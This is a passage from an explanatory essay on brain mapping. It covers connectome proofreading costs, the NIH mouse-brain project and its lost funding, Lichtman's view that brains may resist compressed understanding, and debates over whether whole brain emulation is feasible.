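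Faster microscopes would barely reduce that cost, so several groups are trying to reduce the proofreading instead. E11 Bio (2024), which developed the PRISM protein barcodes, expects its method to make whole-brain connectomics at least 100 times cheaper. A hundredfold reduction in Wellcome's total would bring the cost for a mouse to between $72 million and $213 million, which is about what Wellcome allowed for imaging alone, or less. E11 Bio is therefore counting on cheaper imaging and segmentation too. Its estimate is also a developer's forecast for its own product.

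Another approach keeps the electron microscope and automates the corrections. Collins and colleagues describe RoboEM, a program that follows a neuron's branches through the images. It made mistakes about as often as human annotators did, and its developers estimated that it cost 400 times less. It also resolved split errors 3.5 times better than flood-filling networks did. If savings like these held up across a whole brain, Wellcome's proofreading figure would be far too high, but nobody has tried RoboEM on anything close to that size.

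### The mouse project

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023 to prepare for mapping a whole mouse brain. Google Research put its funding at $150 million across 11 projects. Harvard led one of them, with Lichtman as principal investigator and partners at Google, the Allen Institute, Princeton, MIT, Cambridge and Johns Hopkins.

The team planned to start with a pilot covering 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampal formation, a region involved in memory and navigation. This was about ten times the largest volume anyone had mapped at that resolution. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024) warned that the pilot's data might exceed tens of petabytes and noted that the whole brain is 50 times larger than the pilot volume.

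In December 2024 Lichtman told Carroll that the consortium was using the first five years to build its tools. He thought it could probably start imaging a whole mouse brain in about five years and "maybe" finish within about five more, which would be around 2034. He said this estimate was for the imaging, so tracing and proofreading would take additional time.

Others have been more cautious. In 2021 John Ngai, who directs the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, estimated that the technology would need at least five more years before anyone could begin mapping a mouse brain. He thought that mapping one with the methods of the time would take "a decade or two". Also in 2021, Denk guessed that imaging one mouse brain would take at least three years if everything went perfectly the first time. Nearly four years after Ngai's estimate, Lichtman still forecast that the start was about five years away. The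 New York Times (2025) reported that mapping a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries with current methods, and that researchers would need new techniques to finish in ten years.

The project then lost its funding in 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled Lichtman's grant, worth $3.3 million the year before, and a related $1.1 million grant to his Harvard colleague Aravinthan Samuel. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that Harvard and Princeton were already building new microscopes for the work. Harvard offered to replace up to 80% of lost grants through June 2026, and the teams considered moving the grant to another institution.

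It's unclear whether the NIH has restored the money, though FindATrial's *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps* lists the project as NIH-funded. Januszewski and Jain referred in September 2026 to ongoing research on fish and mice, so some work on mice has continued. Lichtman made his forecast before the cancellation, so 2034 now looks early unless faster methods have made up for the disruption.

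### Getting a human brain

Clay Reid of the Allen Institute told the Simons Foundation in 2021 that a map of the human brain made with electron microscopes was several decades away. He thought a mouse map might reveal wiring rules that would spare researchers from mapping every human synapse. Lichtman said in the same article that mapping a whole mouse brain would show whether it makes sense to go on to bigger brains.

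Another difficulty, which faster microscopes won't solve, is getting a fresh human brain. Nobody can pump fixative through a living person as researchers do with a mouse, and Lichtman told Carroll he didn't know how anyone could get a human brain as fresh as a mouse's "without breaking the law, or breaking someone's heart". The H01 tissue didn't pose this problem because surgeons had to remove it anyway, but no operation removes a whole brain.

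Post-mortem brains are available, but most go into fixative 20 to 40 hours after death. By then, Lichtman said, the finest structures have swollen, so researchers can't be sure that what they see is normal. He acknowledged that some scientists think a post-mortem brain can still give very useful data if it isn't too old.

Lichtman raised the possibility of waiting at a dying person's bedside and fixing the brain at the moment of death, but said he didn't want to go there. His objection is mostly ethical, and it may carry less weight if the donor had agreed in advance. It would still be unclear how much of the wiring could be traced if the fixative arrived within minutes. Lichtman gave no evidence on this, but he suspects that the wiring is already affected by the time a person is brain-dead.

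## Would a complete map let anyone understand or emulate a brain?

Lichtman thinks a complete map would be very useful but probably wouldn't let anyone understand the brain. When Carroll asked him in 2024 whether neuroscientists were getting closer to understanding it, he said "No" and compared the field to a climber who has gone three feet up Everest. He has held this view for years. Tim Urban reported in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017) that Lichtman starts his courses by asking students to picture full knowledge of the brain as a mile-long road and guess how far scientists have got. They guess anything up to three-quarters of a mile, but Lichtman's answer is about three inches.

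Lichtman also argues that neuroscience may never fully understand the brain, however good the maps become. His estimate that the field has gone three inches of a mile doesn't by itself rule out eventual success.

### Description without understanding

Lichtman told Carroll that understanding something means having a compressed version of it, a gist that lets you do without the details. But a brain may have no compressed version, in which case the shortest full account of it would be as complicated as the brain itself. No human could hold that much information in mind, so researchers could describe a brain completely and still not understand it.

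Lichtman often compares the brain to New York City. If someone asked whether you understand New York, you would probably ask what they mean. He told Nautilus in early 2020 that the trouble is how much is going on at once, not a lack of data, because language can only deal with one idea after another. He told Carroll that you can describe a dictionary as alphabetical, but the words are what matter, and no summary can preserve them all.

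The dictionary example partly counts against him. Someone who knows that the words are in alphabetical order can find any of them, and understands how a dictionary works without having read it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying brains into computers, defines understanding much as Lichtman does, as a compressed representation in the researcher's mind, but requires it to cover only the "salient aspects" of the system. Such a summary is much easier to find than one that has to keep everything.

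How far a brain's wiring can be compressed also depends on whether it came from genes or from other sources, such as chance. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes, while a list of the synapses in a human brain would take at least 6 petabytes. The wiring that genes determine must therefore have a far shorter description than the list, even after allowing for the machinery that cells use to read the genes. The wiring that comes from chance can't be compressed, but nobody needs to understand it.

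The rest comes from experience, and here Lichtman's argument is much stronger. Each person's memories are unique, and he told Carroll he wasn't sure there was any way to compress them. He allowed that researchers might one day work out how a single experience becomes wiring, and then apply the same idea to other experiences. That would show how memory works, but not what a particular person remembers.

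### Would evolution have found a simpler brain?

Lichtman thinks brains can't be compressed because, if a simpler version existed, "the brains would've been simpler". This assumes that evolution favours simplicity and is good at finding it. Extra wiring does use energy and space, so there is some selection pressure against it.

But his own evidence suggests the pressure is weak. Later in the same interview, he said the roundworm *C. elegans* has far more wires than a human designer would give an animal with 300 neurons, and that nobody really knows why most of them are there. He also said it doesn't matter how complicated a brain is, because "all it has to do is work". The axons his group mapped in mouse muscle took wasteful detours. Jain and Lichtman write that evolution turns random accidents into "ingenious tweaks, or sometimes less elegant kludges".

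Even if evolution had produced a brain with the fewest possible parts, there might still be a short description of what those parts do. Hayworth (2015) notes in *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading* that the retina, for example, has several layers of neurons, yet researchers know what they compute. Each output cell responds to the contrast between a small spot in the image and the area around it, and to how this contrast changes over time. Hayworth says a small camera and a microprocessor could easily do the same. The retina is an unusually easy case, and most of the cortex may have no such simple description, but it shows that many neurons can together perform a simple computation.

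So the evolutionary premise looks wrong. A brain full of kludges would still be very hard to reverse-engineer, which is how Jain and Lichtman explain the slow progress on worms. But a brain that is hard to reverse-engineer may still have a short account, and better tools could make the work easier.

### Understanding as prediction

In their 2026 essay, Jain and Lichtman propose a different test for understanding a circuit, which is whether researchers can simulate its activity and predict what would happen if they silenced some neurons or cut some connections. A further test is whether an AI model can generate artificial connectomes that nobody can tell apart from real ones. They expect AI to be essential to all of this, since people are unlikely to derive a simple model from biological data by hand.

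Lichtman had already told Nautilus in 2020 that the meaning of "understanding" would have to evolve. He used the stock market as an example, saying that the best way to make money there is probably to know how to use the data, which may have nothing to do with economics.

Lichtman's hopes for prediction seem to have risen. In December 2024 he told Carroll that a complete description of a brain might be the best anyone could do, and that describing a brain was very different from predicting what it would do. Just over a year later, the essay treated prediction as a realistic goal. Some of that optimism may be Jain's, since he leads Google's connectomics team and published an article in 2023 on how AI could help people understand the brain.

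The essay doesn't answer Lichtman's older argument, though. A neural network that predicts a circuit perfectly might be as hard to follow as the circuit itself, and then nobody would understand either in the ordinary sense.

Generating artificial connectomes is the most interesting of these tests because passing it could refute Lichtman. If a model much smaller than the maps used to train it could produce realistic wiring, it would contain a compressed account of how brains of that kind are wired. Lichtman would then be wrong about brains in general, though he could still be right about one person's memories. Google's computer-generated neuron shapes are a small step in this direction, but they are single cells rather than circuits.

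### Where signals can flow

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces the working of a brain from detailed data about it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from simulation. They treat a brain as a system with a state *x* that changes over time, depending on its input *I*, and produces an output *O*:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation gives nearly the same outputs as the original when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. An emulation must also use the same rule *f*, though it can label the states differently, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. No model of a brain is likely to meet this definition exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which makes tiny errors grow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller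 than the brain's own noise.

Lichtman objects to emulation because a connectome doesn't provide *f*. He told Carroll that a wiring diagram shows "where the information could flow" but not how it flows. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it shows which parts of *x* can directly affect which others. It leaves out the neurons' initial activity and most of the rule for how those parts affect each other.

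He mentioned several things that are missing:

- **Synaptic strength.** A list of connections doesn't give the strength of each synapse.
- **Cell properties.** The same input may produce one pulse in one neuron and a burst in another, depending on the ion channels in their membranes. Lichtman thinks it would be too complicated to work out a neuron's behaviour from its channels. The easiest way is to stimulate the cell and record its response, which nobody can do once the tissue is fixed.
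- **Timing.** A neuron may fire only if enough inputs arrive together.
- **Modulators.** Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit works. Jain and Lichtman note that they often do this without altering any structure that a standard microscope could detect.

Researchers can recover some of this from the images. Hayworth cites studies showing that a synapse's size and other visible features correlate strongly with its strength. He also describes an experiment in which researchers labelled recently grown synapses in the motor cortex of mice that had learned a movement task, then used light to shrink them. The mice got worse at that task compared with a control task. This is good evidence that some learning is stored in changes visible under a microscope, but it doesn't help with ion channels or modulators.

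Jain and Lichtman hope that AI can fill in the rest. Researchers would record from some of the neurons in a piece of living tissue, then map all of its wiring. A model could learn from both which synaptic strengths and cell properties best explain the recordings. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) warn that very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal. Recordings alone also often fit many different model settings. They therefore want more experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure what happens to the others.

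### Worms and flies

When Carroll suggested that the amount of data made it hard to imagine simulating a human being, Lichtman replied that even simulating a worm with 300 neurons is "a challenge". Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, and critics often say it has explained very little.

Lichtman thinks this is unfair. In Scientific American's *Mapping the Brain to Understand the Mind*, he described how he and his colleagues compared worm connectomes from eight stages of development. The youngest worms had a lot of feedback in their wiring, as if they were checking an answer before acting on it, while older worms had more direct routes from sensation to movement. Comparing maps led to a real discovery here, but that discovery is far from enough to predict what a worm will do next.

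Zanichelli and colleagues report that models combining a worm's nervous system with its body and surroundings can now reproduce some basic behaviours, but simulating a worm still seems to be a challenge. Researchers have managed to record only about half of the worm's neurons at once, so they can't check most of what such a model does inside.

Anyone simulating a worm would also have to choose which one. Lichtman said about 40% of the connections were unique to each animal. He was speaking from memory and thought there had been 12 worms, but he and Jain count eight connectomes in their essay. Those eight came from worms of different ages, so age may explain some of the differences unless the 40% figure already accounts for it.

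Lichtman suspects that many of these connections, which are mostly weak, are background noise. If so, a model of a typical worm could leave them out. Someone copying a particular person couldn't leave out such connections as readily, because they would want to keep what makes that person different from others. It's unclear whether human memories depend mostly on a few strong connections or on many weak ones.

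The fly models are more encouraging than Lichtman's remarks about worms suggest. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models based on the adult fly's connectome now span the whole brain and have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what some circuits do in feeding and grooming. Jain and Lichtman cite a 2024 paper by Lappalainen and colleagues, whose connectome-based networks predicted neural activity across the fly's visual system. These results would be very surprising if researchers could learn little from wiring about how signals flow. In these circuits at least, the map seems to narrow down *f* a great deal.

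But getting certain circuits right is much easier than emulating a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues scored models of several species on ten measures, and no model did well on all of them. Most models still leave out modulators. An emulation would also have to keep learning, so its synapses would have to change with experience as the fly's do. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet infer function directly from structure. Lichtman makes the same point, but they don't take it from him. They use his group's work mainly as data, listing H01 among the largest maps of mammalian brain. Their estimate of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human brain is similar to his.

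### Copying without understanding

Even if nobody ever understands a brain, as Lichtman predicts, that wouldn't rule out copying one, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. Emulation requires a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but not an explanation of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. For example, if thinking depends on neurons firing in rhythm, an accurate model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody knows what it's for.

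Lichtman seems to accept that an emulated brain could work without anyone understanding it. When Nautilus raised the idea of a machine with the same wiring as a human brain, he called it scary and said people would understand it no better than they understand deep learning. So his argument about compression isn't an argument against emulation. At most, it suggests that emulation would take a lot of resources, because a copy of something that can't be compressed has to include everything.

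The physiology missing from a connectome is a more serious problem. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation needs some understanding, because someone has to decide which data to collect. They assume that the brain has "scale separation", meaning that a simpler rule can replace everything that happens below some level of detail. For example, you can emulate a computer by copying its bits and ignoring the electric currents. A turbulent fluid has no such level, and they accept that emulation isn't feasible if the brain has none either.

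Most of the experts polled at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between a network of firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each part of a cell. Two thought early emulations might have to include the states of individual protein complexes and their locations in the cell. Even a network of firing neurons, the simplest of these levels, requires the firing properties of neurons and the changing states of synapses, which a connectome doesn't include. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of detail as an open question.

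An emulation would also be difficult to test. Lichtman told Carroll that nobody has fully described what any animal can do, so a model could pass every available test and still be wrong about behavior that nobody has tested.

Sandberg and Bostrom set out their idea of emulation before Lichtman's group had made its large brain maps, and they don't mention him there, but their numbers are close to his. The workshop settled on voxels of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which at one byte each would come to about a zettabyte for a human brain.

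Hayworth attended the Oxford workshop and co-authored the 2015 mouse cortex map from Lichtman's group. He thinks uploading a human mind is possible, and he bases his case mainly on research into synapses and cognition. He argues that the brain stores learning mostly in the pattern and strength of its connections. If an artificial retina could replace a real one, he says, a simulation could in principle replace the visual cortex, and eventually the whole brain.

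This only works if each replacement responds exactly as the original would, which requires the physiology that Lichtman says is missing. The two agree that the brain is physical, and Lichtman told Carroll that there is no "magic" in it beyond enormous complexity. They disagree about how much a very good map would leave out.

Hayworth doesn't expect uploading soon. He estimated in 2015 that scanning one human brain would take 3,000 of the fastest microscopes about ten years, and wrote that anyone promising widespread uploading within a few decades is "either mistaken or lying". He hopes to preserve brains until the technology is ready. He points to a method researchers had tested on animals, pumping fixative and then a kind of antifreeze through the brain and storing it at −135°C. The animals were under anaesthetic when the pumping began, so using the method on people would raise the ethical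 problem Lichtman said he didn't want to go into.

Sandberg and Bostrom also wanted forecasts to consider whether artificial intelligence would overtake emulation, which now looks very likely. Lichtman hoped to image a mouse brain by about 2034, but that was before he lost his grant, and a human brain is more than 2,000 times larger. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend working out which details matter in worms, fish and flies before anyone spends heavily on emulating mammals. AI could speed up the tracing and modelling enormously, but someone would still have to slice and image the brain.
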